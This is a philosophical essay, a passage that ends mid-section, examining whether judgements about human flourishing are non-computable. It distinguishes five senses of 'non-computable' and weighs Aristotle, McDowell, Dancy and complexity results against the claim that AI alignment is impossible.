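# Is the good life non-computable, and would that make AI alignment impossible?

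## The claim, its premises and the meanings of "non-computable"

The non-computability claim is that no algorithm can produce judgements about what makes a human life go well. Some philosophers and critics of artificial intelligence (AI) use it to argue that nobody can align AI systems with human flourishing, however much the technology improves. The claim draws on ethics and computability theory, two fields that are seldom combined. The ethics comes mainly from the tradition that goes back to Aristotle, in which living well takes trained judgement about particular situations. Computability theory is the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a mechanical procedure can solve, and since the 1930s it has included proofs that some well-defined problems have no such procedure.

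Whether the argument works depends a good deal on what "non-computable" means. Writers use the word, and related phrases such as "no algorithm" and "cannot be programmed", to mean at least five different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

### Basic terms

The good life, also called flourishing or, in Greek, *eudaimonia*, is a life that goes well as a whole for the person who lives it. What a person needs to flourish depends on age and circumstance. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to support flourishing, points out that different things help children and adults flourish, and that scarcity may call for different things than abundance.

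Suppose a woman of 45 asks whether she should leave a secure job to care for her father, who lives in another city. The answer depends on her pension, his health, how much she likes the work, how the two of them get on and whether anyone else could help. These considerations also affect each other. Her father's request that she come is normally a reason to go, but if he has spent thirty years using such requests to keep her close, it may be a reason to stay where she is. Her question seems to need a holistic judgement, which is a verdict on a whole case in which the weight of each consideration depends on the others present.

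An algorithm, such as long division, is a finite list of instructions that a person or machine can follow step by step without insight or discretion. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing made this idea precise by describing an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a finite table of rules. Almost all computer scientists accept that whatever an algorithm can do, some Turing machine can do. A function pairs each input with one output, and it is computable if a single Turing machine stops with the right output for every input.

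This definition is easy to misapply to ethics because computability is a property of a whole family of questions, not of a single question. If the woman's question has a right answer, yes or no, then either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which. Only the general problem of taking a description of anyone's situation and returning the right verdict could be uncomputable.

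The input can also include as much detail as we like, such as a person's age, history and present wishes. A function of those inputs can return different verdicts as they change, and it may still be computable. *Positive Alignment* holds that alignment cannot be "a static mapping from inputs to outputs", because people's needs, values and vulnerabilities change. That is a good reason not to give someone the same advice at 45 as at 20, but it doesn't show that the right advice is non-computable.

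Alignment means making an AI system act in accordance with human intentions, interests or values, which can conflict. A system that drafts the woman's resignation letter when she asks for it carries out her intention but may not serve her interests. The argument below concerns her flourishing, which is an especially demanding target.

### The argument in premises

Written out, the argument runs:

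- P1. Whether a choice or a life is good depends on a holistic judgement of particulars.
- P2. No algorithm produces such judgements.
- P3. An AI system does only what some algorithm does.
- P4. A system is aligned to the good life only if it can produce those judgements.
- Conclusion. So no AI system can be aligned to the good life.

The conclusion follows from P2, P3 and P4. By P3, for any AI system, some algorithm does whatever the system does. By P2, no algorithm produces the judgements in question, so no AI system produces them. By P4, alignment to the good life requires these judgements, so no AI system, present or future, is aligned to it.

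That derivation does not use P1, which is there to make P2 believable. If the goodness of a life were the sum of a few measurable quantities, simple arithmetic would be enough to compute it, and P2 would be clearly false.

P2 does not follow logically from P1, however, because many computable functions are holistic in the sense just defined. *On the computational complexity of ethics* (Stenseke, 2024) gives an example in which someone at a salad bar scores each ingredient from −10 to +10. Sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple each score above 9, but together they score −10. No method that adds fixed scores for single ingredients can produce this result, but a table with one entry for every combination can record it exactly, and a computer can read that table. Holism therefore rules out adding fixed weights, but the defender of P2 needs a further argument to rule out algorithms in general.

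P3 is the least contentious premise, at least for AI that runs on digital computers. A trained neural network performs a very long series of arithmetical operations on its input. P3 covers algorithms of any origin, so it applies even though nobody wrote the network's behaviour down as rules.

The argument is valid only if P2 and P4 have the same scope. If P2 means that no algorithm gets every case right, then P4 must mean that alignment requires getting every case right, which is a demanding standard. If P4 means only that alignment requires good judgement in most cases, then P2 must be the much stronger claim that no algorithm manages even that. The weaker versions of P2 and P4 are both plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Both premises must also use "produce" in the same sense, whether that is returning the right verdict or reaching it through understanding.

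### Five meanings of "non-computable"

The table gives a test for each meaning. A judgement is non-computable in the sense named if the answer to the question is no.

| Meaning | Test | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncodifiable | Does any finite set of principles give the right verdict in every case, without further judgement? | On many views, when honesty should give way to kindness |
| Impossible for us to specify | Can anyone write down explicitly what the system should do or value? | What makes a face a particular friend's face |
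| Uncomputable | Does some Turing machine give the right output for every input? | Whether any given program will eventually stop |
| Intractable | Could a real machine finish the calculation with the time and memory it has? | Perfect play in chess |
| Impossible to verify in a machine | Can anyone establish that a given machine gives the right outputs? | Whether any given program always answers "yes" |

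To call ethics uncodifiable is to hold that the principles do not exist. Specification depends on human ability, so it could be impossible even if the right description exists, because it might be too hard for anyone to write.

People do try to write such a specification. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) includes a rubric for scoring the answers of AI systems, in which each question has a weight. Promoting harmful behaviour has a weight of −100, showing more compassion than one would expect of a trained professional has 2, considering long-term effects has 1, and being concise has 0.25. This is a specification, since it sets out what counts and how much. But it falls well short of codifying anything, because someone still has to judge whether an answer was compassionate, and being concise has the same weight whether the question is about a bus timetable or about leaving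 a job to look after one's father.

Chess shows how intractability differs from the other meanings of "non-computable". Its rules are complete and explicit, and they bring every game to an end, so a program could in principle work backwards from all the final positions and label each earlier one a win, a loss or a draw. Perfect play is therefore computable, but no real machine could complete the calculation. Programs have still beaten the best human players since the 1990s, because winning requires better moves than the opponent's, not perfect play.

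*Will AI Technology Cause More Problems Than It Can Solve?*, an essay in the online magazine VoegelinView, cites chess and Go as the sort of task that suits AI, because the rules determine every allowable move in advance. The essay is right about the allowable moves, but the rules of Go do not list the strong ones, and no master can list them all. Skill at these games therefore already goes beyond what the rules state.

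Face recognition is hard to specify. Most people recognise a friend at once, even from an odd angle or after ten years, but cannot state the rule they used. Programmers did not find a satisfactory rule either, yet networks trained on large collections of photographs now recognise faces quickly on a phone. So a task can be both computable and tractable even when every attempt to write down how it is done has failed. In a generous sense of "principle", the trained network is itself a finite set of principles applied without judgement, and everything computable is codifiable in that sense. But philosophers who deny that ethics is codifiable usually have in mind principles that a person could grasp and follow, unlike the millions of numerical settings in a network.

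The halting problem, by contrast, shows that a problem can be specified exactly and still be non-computable. The problem is to determine whether a given program, started on a given input, will ever stop. It is clear what a right answer would be, but Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

Verification differs from the other four because a task can be easy to specify and perform even though no general method exists for checking whether a program performs it. Answering "yes" to every question is one such task. Anyone can specify it, and a one-line program does it instantly. But it follows from the halting result that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it always answers "yes". Particular programs, such as that one-line program, may still be easy to check.

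Only the strict meaning, uncomputable, implies P2 as it stands. If judgements about the good life are merely uncodifiable, P2 follows only if every algorithm also amounts to a set of principles in the philosophers' sense, and the face-recognising network is evidence against that. If people cannot specify the judgements, nobody can write the algorithm by hand, but a training process might still arrive at it. If the judgements are intractable, no machine will find the exact answer every time, but approximations remain possible. If verification is impossible, that supports a different conclusion, that people could not know a system was aligned even if it was.

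### Complexity results about ethical theories

A small technical literature supports the intractable reading. Computational complexity theory classifies solvable problems by how much time and memory they require as the input grows. A problem is usually called tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube, and intractable if the growth is exponential or worse. Stenseke applies this theory to consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes; deontology, which judges them by duties and rules; and virtue ethics, which he approaches through the problem of learning good character from experience.

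One of Stenseke's results concerns an agent who wants the best plan of action. He gives the agent an "oracle" that instantly returns the moral value of any plan's outcome, so the agent never has to predict or evaluate anything. Picking the best single action out of n then takes n questions to the oracle. But actions interact, so a plan's value may differ from the sum of its actions' values. To be sure of finding the best plan, the agent has to ask about all 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of actions.

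The woman with the ailing father might list ten steps she could take, such as asking for unpaid leave, letting her flat or hiring a carer for two days a week. Those ten steps form 1,023 combinations. Thirty steps form 1,073,741,823, and at one a second she would need about 34 years to consider them. It surely also matters whether she talks to her father before or after handing in her notice, and if order counts, the number of plans grows even faster. Four steps give 15 combinations but 64 ordered plans, and ten steps give nearly ten million ordered plans.

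Without the oracle, the agent must predict outcomes, which makes the problem harder still. One standard tool for prediction is the Bayesian network, a diagram of events that records how the probability of each depends on the others. Calculating exact probabilities in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method. Approximating them to a guaranteed accuracy is also NP-hard.

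Following rules does not reliably avoid this computational difficulty. Checking each possible action against one's own preferences, as a simple version of the golden rule requires, takes little computation, but finding a stable set of strategies that gives a whole community the greatest joint benefit is again NP-hard in general. An earlier paper, *On the computational complexity of action evaluations*, found hedonism less complex to compute than consequentialism and deontology, which it placed in equivalent complexity classes.

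Stenseke concludes from results like these that "perfect moral machines are impossible". The word "perfect" matters because his theorems mostly concern exact solutions in the worst case. They also assume P ≠ NP, a conjecture that most computer scientists believe but no one has proved. He acknowledges that small inputs may cause no difficulty, and that many problems become manageable if a good enough answer is acceptable or the problem has some regularity to exploit.

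The result about plans also does not fit the argument from P1 to P4. The oracle supplies the verdict on any single plan without computation, so all the difficulty lies in searching through the plans, whereas for a defender of P2 the verdict itself is the hard part. Also, neither the woman nor a computer can survey a billion plans. Because of such limits, Stenseke proposes that a moral theory meant to guide action should demand only what its followers have the resources to work out. If he is right, intractability is a reason to expect less of both people and machines, and does not show that people can do something here that machines cannot.

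### Who makes the claim, and in which sense

Stenseke stays with one meaning and defines it. Proponents of the non-computability claim are often less careful.

Baek (2020) uses the strict sense in *How to Solve Moral Conundrums with Computability Theory*, which is about the ethics of creating new people rather than about AI. Baek identifies what is good with uncomputability. He defines a good action as "an arbitrary Turing machine", and a life worth living as one that contains the outputs of such actions. He then applies a theorem related to the halting problem, which states that no algorithm can settle, for every program, any non-trivial question about the program's behaviour. He concludes that nobody can decide by algorithm that a good action is good. The underlying thought is appealing. Baek writes that there is no algorithm for loving one's child, and that a racist wrongs people by reducing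 them to a fixed model.

The theorem adds little to that thought, because uncomputability was built into the definitions. Baek has to classify saving a drowning child as the avoidance of harm, and a birthday present as a "shallow" benefit, to keep obvious and predictable goods from counting against him. The argument also has a technical problem, because the theorem concerns the class of all programs, and no single program has the property of being "arbitrary". Each actual good deed would be a specific Turing machine, and the theorem implies nothing about specific machines.

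*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (Passamonti, 2024) uses three of the five meanings in a single argument. Passamonti says that moral reasoning is "computationally intractable" for machines that infer their moral principles from data. In standard usage, this would mean that they could do it, but only with an enormous amount of computation. The reason he gives, however, is the halting problem, which concerns uncomputability. His example is about verification. A military drone is closing on an airbase when civilians gather near the target. Passamonti imagines a separate "Moral Checking Machine" and argues that it could not establish for certain, in advance, whether the drone's program will reach a new decision or go on calculating while the strike proceeds. He concludes that the drone is not a moral agent, because a moral agent must be able to decide in all circumstances.

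The conclusion does not follow from the example. A drone whose program in fact always reaches a decision meets Passamonti's condition, whether or not any checker could have certified it beforehand. He also grants that his argument does not make all of the drone's decisions incomputable. The example supports doubt about whether such a program can be certified in advance, which is reasonable when missiles are involved, but this is different from the doubt in his title.

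The VoegelinView essay makes the claim about alignment most directly, but it shifts between two other senses of "non-computable". It first says that there are no moral algorithms, because moral rules conflict and only the exact circumstances settle which should give way. This is the uncodifiable sense. Later it says that goodness, truth and knowledge can't be programmed into a computer because nobody can define them, which is a point about specification. The second reason is weak as it stands, since neural networks can recognise a friend's face without anyone having defined that face for them. The case for the first rests largely on Aristotle's account of practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for and to act on it.

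## Practical wisdom and why it is said not to reduce to rules

### Aristotle on rules and particular cases

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that general statements about how to live always need someone with judgement to apply them. He wrote it in the fourth century BC, long before anyone had a precise idea of an algorithm, so nothing in it is about computation.

In Book I of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle warns against expecting more exactness from a subject than it allows. It would be foolish to demand proofs from an orator, as we do from a mathematician. Ethics is closer to the orator's subject, because things that are usually good sometimes do harm. Wealth has ruined some people and courage has got others killed, so generalisations about them hold only "for the most part".

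Book II describes each virtue as a mean between too much and too little, as courage lies between rashness and cowardice. Aristotle means a mean "relative to us" rather than an arithmetical midpoint. If ten pounds of food is too much and two pounds too little, a trainer won't prescribe six to everyone, because six may be too little for Milo, a famous wrestler, and too much for a beginner. A computer could work out Milo's portion from a table of body weights and training schedules. But the right amount of anger depends on who is angry, with whom, about what and for how long, and nobody has such a table for anger. Aristotle's definition of virtue refers to the way a practically wise person would find the mean, and it contains no formula for finding it.

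Aristotle applies the same thought to law in Book V. Lawmakers have to write in general terms and cannot foresee every case. In the *Rhetoric*, he mentions a man who strikes someone while wearing a ring and so, by the letter of the law, has wounded him with an iron weapon. A fair judge decides such a case as the lawmaker would have if he had known of it. Aristotle calls this equity, and compares it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the shape of the stone. He attributes the difficulty to the variety of human affairs, not to bad drafting by the lawmaker.

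Book VI is about practical wisdom, which concerns particulars because people always act in particular situations. Someone who knows that light meat is healthy, but not which meats are light, will be less use to a sick person than someone who knows only that chicken is healthy. Aristotle says young people can be excellent at geometry but are not practically wise, because practical wisdom takes experience and experience takes time. He advises us to listen to older people's opinions even when they can't prove them, since experience has taught them to see correctly.

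In this account, practical wisdom depends so heavily on experience that some critics of AI fear people will lose that wisdom if they leave their decisions to machines. But neural networks also learn from examples, and an ability that nobody can teach as a theorem may still be learnable from cases.

Aristotle accepts some exceptionless rules. He says there is no right time or right way to commit adultery, theft or murder. He also does not prove that a longer and more careful generalisation would fail where the short ones do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) suggests that he might be the "forefather" of moral particularism, the view that morality does not rest on principles, but notes that scholars disagree about this.

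### McDowell's argument

McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979), which much of the later debate draws on, tries to show why no such generalisation is needed. He begins with kindness. We can rely on a kind person to act kindly when a situation calls for it, and they do so because the situation calls for it. They must therefore be aware of what it calls for. Since this awareness is reliable, McDowell counts it as knowledge, and he compares it to perception.

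He then argues that nobody can have this knowledge for one virtue alone. Suppose something I am about to do will upset one person, but another person has a right to it. If I am merely gentle with people's feelings, I will do the wrong thing. To be kind without ever acting wrongly, I have to notice rights as well as feelings, and see which matters more here. Any considerations can turn up together, so fully having one virtue requires having all the others. On this view, virtue is a single, complex sensitivity to what situations require.

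McDowell thinks it is quite implausible "to an unprejudiced eye" that what a virtuous person knows is a set of general principles. If it were, every good judgement would be deduced from a principle and a fact about the situation, which together imply what to do. In his view, however subtle the rules, a case would eventually come up in which applying them mechanically would strike the person who wrote them as wrong, even though that person had not changed their mind about anything.

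McDowell gives little direct argument for the claim that ethics cannot be codified. The history of the subject offers some support. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* points out that brilliant philosophers have looked for principles that codify morality, and that none of their proposals has won wide agreement. But this could be because the code is very hard to find, or because people disagree about morality.

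McDowell spends much more effort on answering an objection to the claim. The objection is that rational people are consistent, and consistency seems to require following some principle that one could in theory state. Without such a principle, the virtuous person's judgements may look like a mere series of reactions. McDowell calls this line of thought a prejudice and attacks it using Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of following a rule.

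Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 on the instruction "Add 2". The pupil continues correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, and insists that he is going on in the same way. Nothing he had done before ruled this out, because any finite series of numbers fits many different rules. Asking him earlier would not have revealed the problem, since he would have sincerely answered that he was adding 2 each time.

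Our only evidence for a mental mechanism that produces the right numbers is the same finite behaviour. We tend to imagine understanding the instruction as having such a mechanism, but supposing that it exists gives us no extra reason to expect 1002 after 1000. McDowell thinks our confidence in 1002 is justified, but that it rests on what people share. He quotes the American philosopher Stanley Cavell, who lists "routes of interest and feeling", senses of humour, and a sense of what is similar to what.

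So even in arithmetic, where there is a formula, continuing in the same way depends on a shared sense of what counts as similar. If this dependence doesn't make arithmetic irrational, it doesn't make ethics irrational either. A person who ends an argument about a hard case by saying "Don't you see?" may still be right.

McDowell also observes that a pupil who is shown what to do in a few cases, and told something about why, can then deal with new ones. If this ability were knowledge of a universal formula, the pupil would have had to guess the formula from very little evidence. McDowell finds it less mysterious to say that the teaching changed which similarities the pupil notices.

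McDowell also describes how people make decisions without a formula. Suppose you are about to leave for a party when you learn that a friend is in trouble and would welcome company, and you stay with the friend. Your concern for your friends and your knowledge that this one needs you are enough to explain what you did. But you may have had other concerns, such as a promise to the host. He thinks you chose your friend over them because your friend's trouble stood out to you as the important fact. He denies that anyone could rank concerns in advance in a way that would settle every case like this.

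He thinks a virtuous person sometimes does not weigh the other considerations at all. When a brave person sees that she must stay and help, the danger is "silenced": it does not count for her as a reason to leave, even an outweighed one, although she values her life as much as anyone does. This counts against a scoring system that always gives danger the same negative score, but a system that could set the score to zero in the right circumstances might still make the same choice.

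### What McDowell's argument implies about machines

Wittgenstein's argument must be about what it is to understand a rule, rather than what machines can compute. The rule in his example, "add 2", is easily computable, so if the example showed that machines cannot do what a rule-follower does, it would show that no machine can count in twos.

McDowell more or less acknowledges this in a parenthesis. He allows that a person might have a physiological mechanism, and that knowing about it could give us good scientific grounds for predicting that they will not write 1004. But he thinks the mechanism would not account for everything. He imagines someone who correctly writes 1002 and 1004, as expected, but feels detached from what he is doing, as if a habit had taken over from his reason, and no longer sees himself as going on in the same way.

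McDowell's argument suggests that understanding is more than having a mechanism that yields correct results. This gives some support to P2, the premise that no algorithm produces judgements about the good life, if producing a judgement means reaching it through understanding, but none if it only means returning the right one.

The comparison with perception does not help P2 much either. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who defend moral principles, observe that a fluent speaker can simply see that a sentence is ungrammatical, even if grammar consists of rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an argument based on rule-following seems to apply wherever people use concepts or reason, including in logic. If so, moral principles would be no worse off than the principles of logic, and few people would regard that as a defeat for moral theory.

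The pupil who writes 1004 illustrates a real difficulty for AI. A system could agree with us on every case we test and then give an answer that appals us, because it had learned a different rule that fitted all those cases. People diverge in this way less often than one might expect, which McDowell explains by their shared human nature and way of life. A trained network shares these only as far as its training gives it something equivalent. That is a good reason to be cautious about relying on such a system in unfamiliar cases, but it doesn't show that no system could get them right.

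### Considerations that change sides

The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends a more radical position than McDowell's, that moral thought does not depend on having a supply of principles at all. His main argument rests on holism about reasons. According to PhilPapers' *Moral Particularism*, he holds that what is a reason in one case may be no reason in another, "or even a reason on the other side".

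The standard example is a funny remark, whose humour is usually a reason to make it. If the remark would also be offensive, the humour may be no reason to make it. If the company is too gloomy, the humour may be a stronger reason than usual. If the joke is about a nervous colleague's stammer, it may hurt him more the funnier it is, so the humour becomes a reason against making it.

Levine, in *Jonathan Dancy’s particularism*, discusses a complicated case of adultery involving promise-breaking, deceit, pleasure and love. We may not know what to conclude, but we tend to assume that we know whether each feature counts for or against the adultery. Dancy denies that we can know this before looking at the case.

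Not all particularists go as far as Dancy. In Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory*, Garrett Cullity defends a weak version on which some considerations count for an act in one case and against it in another, while others always count the same way. Causing an animal to suffer is a plausible example of the second kind, since it is hard to think of a case in which the suffering itself counts in favour of the act.

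Holism does not rule out principles. One holistic rule is that humour counts in favour of a remark unless the remark hurts someone, in which case it counts against. McKeever and Ridge give the example of Immanuel Kant, who arguably thought that someone's happiness counts in favour of an action if the action is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing. Others, including Brad Hooker, prefer to put all the conditions into the reason. The reason for making the remark is then that it would be funny, harmless and welcome, and this fuller reason may always count in favour. One objection is that reasons this specific would seldom recur, so people would hardly ever act for the same reason twice.

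Dancy replies that if holism is true, any principles that happened to hold would be "cosmic accidents". McKeever and Ridge answer that this depends on what goodness is. For example, if being good is the same thing as being a pleasure without malice, the corresponding principle is no accident. This dispute hardly matters for P2, because a machine can compute an accidental regularity as easily as a necessary one.

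One particularist thesis comes close to P2 in its strict sense. Selim Berker argues that particularists must also hold that the function that combines all the reasons in a situation into a verdict cannot be finitely expressed. Taken literally, this would make the verdicts uncomputable, because an algorithm is a finite text. It would also be a stronger claim than uncomputability, since the halting problem can be stated in a sentence even though no algorithm solves it.

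The examples show only that what a consideration contributes depends on the other considerations. A table of combinations can record that dependence, so the examples do not support so strong a thesis. Berker uses the thesis as an objection to particularism. He argues that if reasons combine in no expressible way, we can no longer explain what it means to say that a consideration "counts in favour" of an action. If particularists drop the thesis, he says, they are committed to a large number of exceptionless principles. They could also take "finitely expressed" to mean that no principle a person could grasp would cover every case. That is easier to believe, but it doesn't imply P2.

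Richard Holton's version of particularism raises a similar issue. He suggests that every moral truth has a principle that explains it, but that no finite set of principles explains them all. A short program can generate an infinite list, such as the list of even numbers, so Holton's view would support P2 only if no program could generate the moral principles.

### Whether there must be a pattern

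Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that Dancy's view would make moral language impossible to learn. Children learn words such as "right" from a limited number of examples, then apply them to new cases in roughly the way other people do. The argument also relies on a principle accepted by nearly everyone in the debate, that two situations cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other way, such as in what someone did, felt or knew. They conclude that right actions must share some pattern in their non-moral features, and that learners respond to it. Without a pattern, the examples could not teach children how to apply the word to new cases.

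Particularists can agree that right actions have something in common but deny that it can be described in non-evaluative terms. In one week, a kind person might visit a neighbour, say nothing when a friend makes a mistake, tell a joke and refuse to lend her brother money. Someone who knows what kindness is sees at once what these actions share, but someone who described them only as movements and sounds might find no resemblance between them. In the jargon, kindness is "shapeless" at the non-evaluative level.

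This is a good reply to anyone who expects a neat formula, but it gives much less support to P2. A child's eyes and ears receive only light and sound, yet the child learns to recognise kindness. Some process must lead from the light and sound to the judgement, even if nobody could summarise what it does.

Particularists and their opponents also accept that there is a function from complete non-moral descriptions of situations to moral verdicts. This follows from the principle that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. Both sides generally agree that the function is not a moral principle because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it would include irrelevant information, consist of an enormous list of alternatives, and explain nothing.

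None of those defects would stop a computer from judging situations well. If a trained network judged situations as well as existing networks recognise faces, particularists could still say that it contained no moral principles, and they would be right in their sense of "principle". But P2 would be false, because the network runs an algorithm.

This does not prove that such a network is possible. Some functions are uncomputable, and the function from situations to moral verdicts might be one of them, but that claim needs a separate argument, which Aristotle, McDowell and Dancy do not give. A good network might also exist in principle but be one that no training method would find. If kindness is shapeless in non-evaluative terms, a learner without anything like human responses might generalise wrongly from the examples. Only experiments, such as training systems on people's ratings and testing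 them on new cases, can show how serious this problem is.

McKeever and Ridge have another argument for principles, which starts from practical wisdom. A practically wise person can judge reliably in a full range of new situations. They argue that this is possible only if a finite number of considerations can serve as reasons and a finite number of conditions can cancel or enable those reasons in regular ways. Practical wisdom would then presuppose exceptionless principles, even if the wise person never thinks about them.

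Schroeder's *A Matter of Principle* (2007) discusses both Dancy's *Ethics Without Principles* and the book in which McKeever and Ridge defend this view. He objects that we often gain knowledge in other areas without principles, and that McKeever and Ridge assume practical wisdom reaches further than it does.

Schroeder's second objection raises a problem for the non-computability claim. If people with practical wisdom judge almost every new case correctly, McKeever and Ridge have a strong argument that morality has a finite structure, which makes P2 harder to believe. If wise people are less reliable than that, the argument is weaker, but there is also less reason to demand that an aligned machine get every case right.

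Even if morality does rest on principles, that would not necessarily help anyone who wants to program them. "Buy low and sell high" explains what success on the stock market consists in, but an investor can't use it to decide which stocks to buy or when to sell them. Moral principles could likewise be true and explanatory but of little use in making a decision.

### Computable rules and the people who apply them

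Seo and Thorson, in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, use the same passage of Wittgenstein as McDowell but hold that ethical rules are computable. They begin with a strong version of the thesis about Turing machines, on which a Turing machine can compute anything the physical world can. They then define a rule as a procedure that relates one situation to another and leaves gaps for whoever applies it to fill in from the context. One of their examples is the rule against taking goods out of a shop without paying. To apply it, a person must first recognise that they are in a shop. This requires further rules, most of which the person applies without noticing. Seo and Thorson conclude that it is "rules all the way down".

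Seo and Thorson assume that human moral reasoning is computational, so their paper is not independent evidence against P2. But it does show that someone can accept Wittgenstein's point about rules and still reject P2.

Seo and Thorson distinguish behaviour that is merely rule-governed from behaviour that is also rule-following. A falling rock is rule-governed because its movement fits a physical law, but it cannot make a mistake. A diner who works out a tip is following a rule and can get it wrong. Other people can point out the error, and they consider this public check essential. If I were the only judge of whether I was following a rule, there would be no difference between following it and believing that I was.

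Turning the rule into computer code doesn't remove the need for other people. A program can print 1002 after 1000, but someone still has to decide whether it is the right program for "Add 2" and whether the machine has run it correctly. Ethical rules need such decisions all the time. Seo and Thorson borrow a story from the American playwright Jean Kerr, who gave her sons a list of rules before a dinner party, including not to use the guest towels or leave their bicycles on the front steps. She forgot to tell them not to eat the daisies on the table, and they ate them.

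A more serious example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983, when an early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. His orders were to pass the alert to his superiors at once. He doubted it, partly because it had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks in what seemed too short a time, and partly because radar operators had reported nothing. He reported a malfunction, and he was right. Seo and Thorson say that, on their assumptions, some set of rules must exist that would reproduce his decision, but they ask how a programmer could have identified those rules. A defender of computable ethics has to take this question about specification seriously.

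Seo and Thorson describe GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion adjustable numbers, as rule-governed but not rule-following. It learned from a fixed body of text and took no part in the continuing discussions in which people correct one another and revise their moral terms, so its ethics could become outdated. This objection is weaker against newer models that developers keep adjusting using human ratings, although rating answers is a rather limited form of moral discussion. Seo and Thorson do not rule out that an AI could take part in full moral discussions. But they worry that such AIs would reason much faster than people and cost very little to copy, so they might dominate the discussions and gradually change the ethical rules.

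Seo and Thorson's account makes the community the judge of whether people are applying a rule correctly. This is a weakness, because reformers often say that their whole community is wrong, and they are sometimes right. Seo and Thorson need to allow for this, because they also say that a whole society may be unfair, in which case a model trained on representative data will learn the unfairness. They also admit that ethics may have no agreed community to appeal to. McDowell avoids this problem because he thinks a shared way of life enables people to see what a situation requires, but their agreement is not what makes it a requirement.

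### Four claims about AI

The VoegelinView essay, which cites figures from August 2023, applies the Aristotelian view to AI and argues that the alignment problem has no solution. Four of its reasons bear on P2.

The first argument is that moral rules conflict, and that adding a rule to settle the conflicts would not help because the answer depends on the exact circumstances. This is a fair objection to a short list of rules in a fixed order. The British philosopher W. D. Ross, who published his own list of duties in 1930, also thought that no principle without exceptions settles what we ought to do overall. But an answer that depends on the circumstances can still be computable if those circumstances are part of the input.

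The second reason is that nobody can write rules for unforeseen situations. The essay cites fifty-five reported incidents in San Francisco in 2023 in which driverless vehicles got in the way of emergency services. One pulled up between a burning car and the firefighters trying to put it out. Gresham College's *Human-led AI* makes a similar point with an imaginary robot that goes out to fetch coffee. Its owner tells it that the coffee isn't so important if something gets in the way, so it comes back without any because it is raining.

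Aristotle made the same observation about lawmakers. It is a good argument against trying to list every situation in advance, but it does not apply to algorithms in general. Long division works on pairs of numbers that nobody has divided before. A trained network will also return an answer in a situation its designers never imagined, so the question is whether that answer is good. The San Francisco incidents show that the cars of 2023 handled some unusual situations badly, but they are not evidence that every possible system would.

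The third reason is that we cannot program what we cannot define. Face recognition is already a counterexample, and the essay provides another when it says that the inner workings of large language models are opaque and that people cannot predict their output. If that is true, engineers have already built systems that do things nobody had defined in advance. The essay makes a similar mistake about babies, who it says have a moral sense at three to five months. It argues that because we do not know how babies acquire this sense, we have no idea how to give it to a machine. But engineers may be able to train an ability into a machine without understanding how it works in either babies or the machine.

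In *Programming Morality*, Emproto reports the views of Schäfer, who discusses the ethical choices that driverless cars face. Schäfer agrees that 2,000 years of philosophy have produced no universal moral theory, but proposes to get as close as possible by translating the existing theories into algorithms. Aristotle's objections are a greater problem for this approach than for training on examples, because an algorithm translated from a theory has the same exceptions and gaps as the theory.

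The fourth reason is that moral judgement needs emotion, which AI lacks. The essay cites research finding that people whose emotional brain areas are damaged or cut off judge by outcomes alone, and that people regard an accidental killing as worse than a failed attempt at murder when researchers temporarily suppress activity in their right hemisphere. Even if the essay describes this research correctly, the research is evidence about how human brains reach moral judgements and does not rule out other ways of reaching them.

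The essay also says that we have to monitor other people's feelings through their faces and tone of voice. That is important, but recognising an emotion is different from having one. A system could learn to tell from a message that the writer is frightened without being frightened itself.

McDowell's use of Cavell suggests a better version of the emotional argument. If people see the same similarities between cases because they share feelings, a machine without those feelings may see different ones. For example, it might learn from human writing which jokes are cruel and still misjudge a kind of cruelty that nobody had written about. This is a reason to expect errors in unfamiliar cases, and tests could show how common they are.

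Emotion also bears on whether a machine has practical wisdom, not only on whether its verdicts are right. For Aristotle, virtue includes having the right feelings, at the right times and towards the right people, and choosing good actions for their own sake. An essay from the Prindle Institute applies a similar distinction to Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants its AI model to think and behave. The essay describes the constitution as a bet. Because Claude can often give the right kinds of moral answers, its developers treat it as if it could judge and reason morally, whether or not it really can. The essay calls the bet reasonable but warns against concluding that such a system is virtuous.

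## Whether the goods in a life can be put on one scale

Another argument for P2, the premise that no algorithm produces judgements about the good life, is that a computer has to turn all the goods in a life into a single number, but those goods have no common unit. A salary comes in pounds, but nobody can say how many pounds a close friendship is worth. The argument is relevant to AI alignment because many alignment methods do represent what people value as a single number.

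### Utility functions and what they require

A single number is convenient because it makes any two outcomes comparable and gives a training process something to increase. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that three common methods assume that a reward or utility function describes people's preferences well. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the function from what people do. Reinforcement learning from human feedback infers it from people's comparisons of outputs, usually by training a reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would rate an output. Direct preference optimisation uses similar comparisons to adjust the system without a separate reward model.

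A utility function *u* gives each option a real number, so that *u*(x) is at least as large as *u*(y) exactly when the person considers x at least as good as y. Such a function exists only if the person's preferences are complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two options, the person either prefers one or considers them equally good. They are transitive if, whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, x is at least as good as z.

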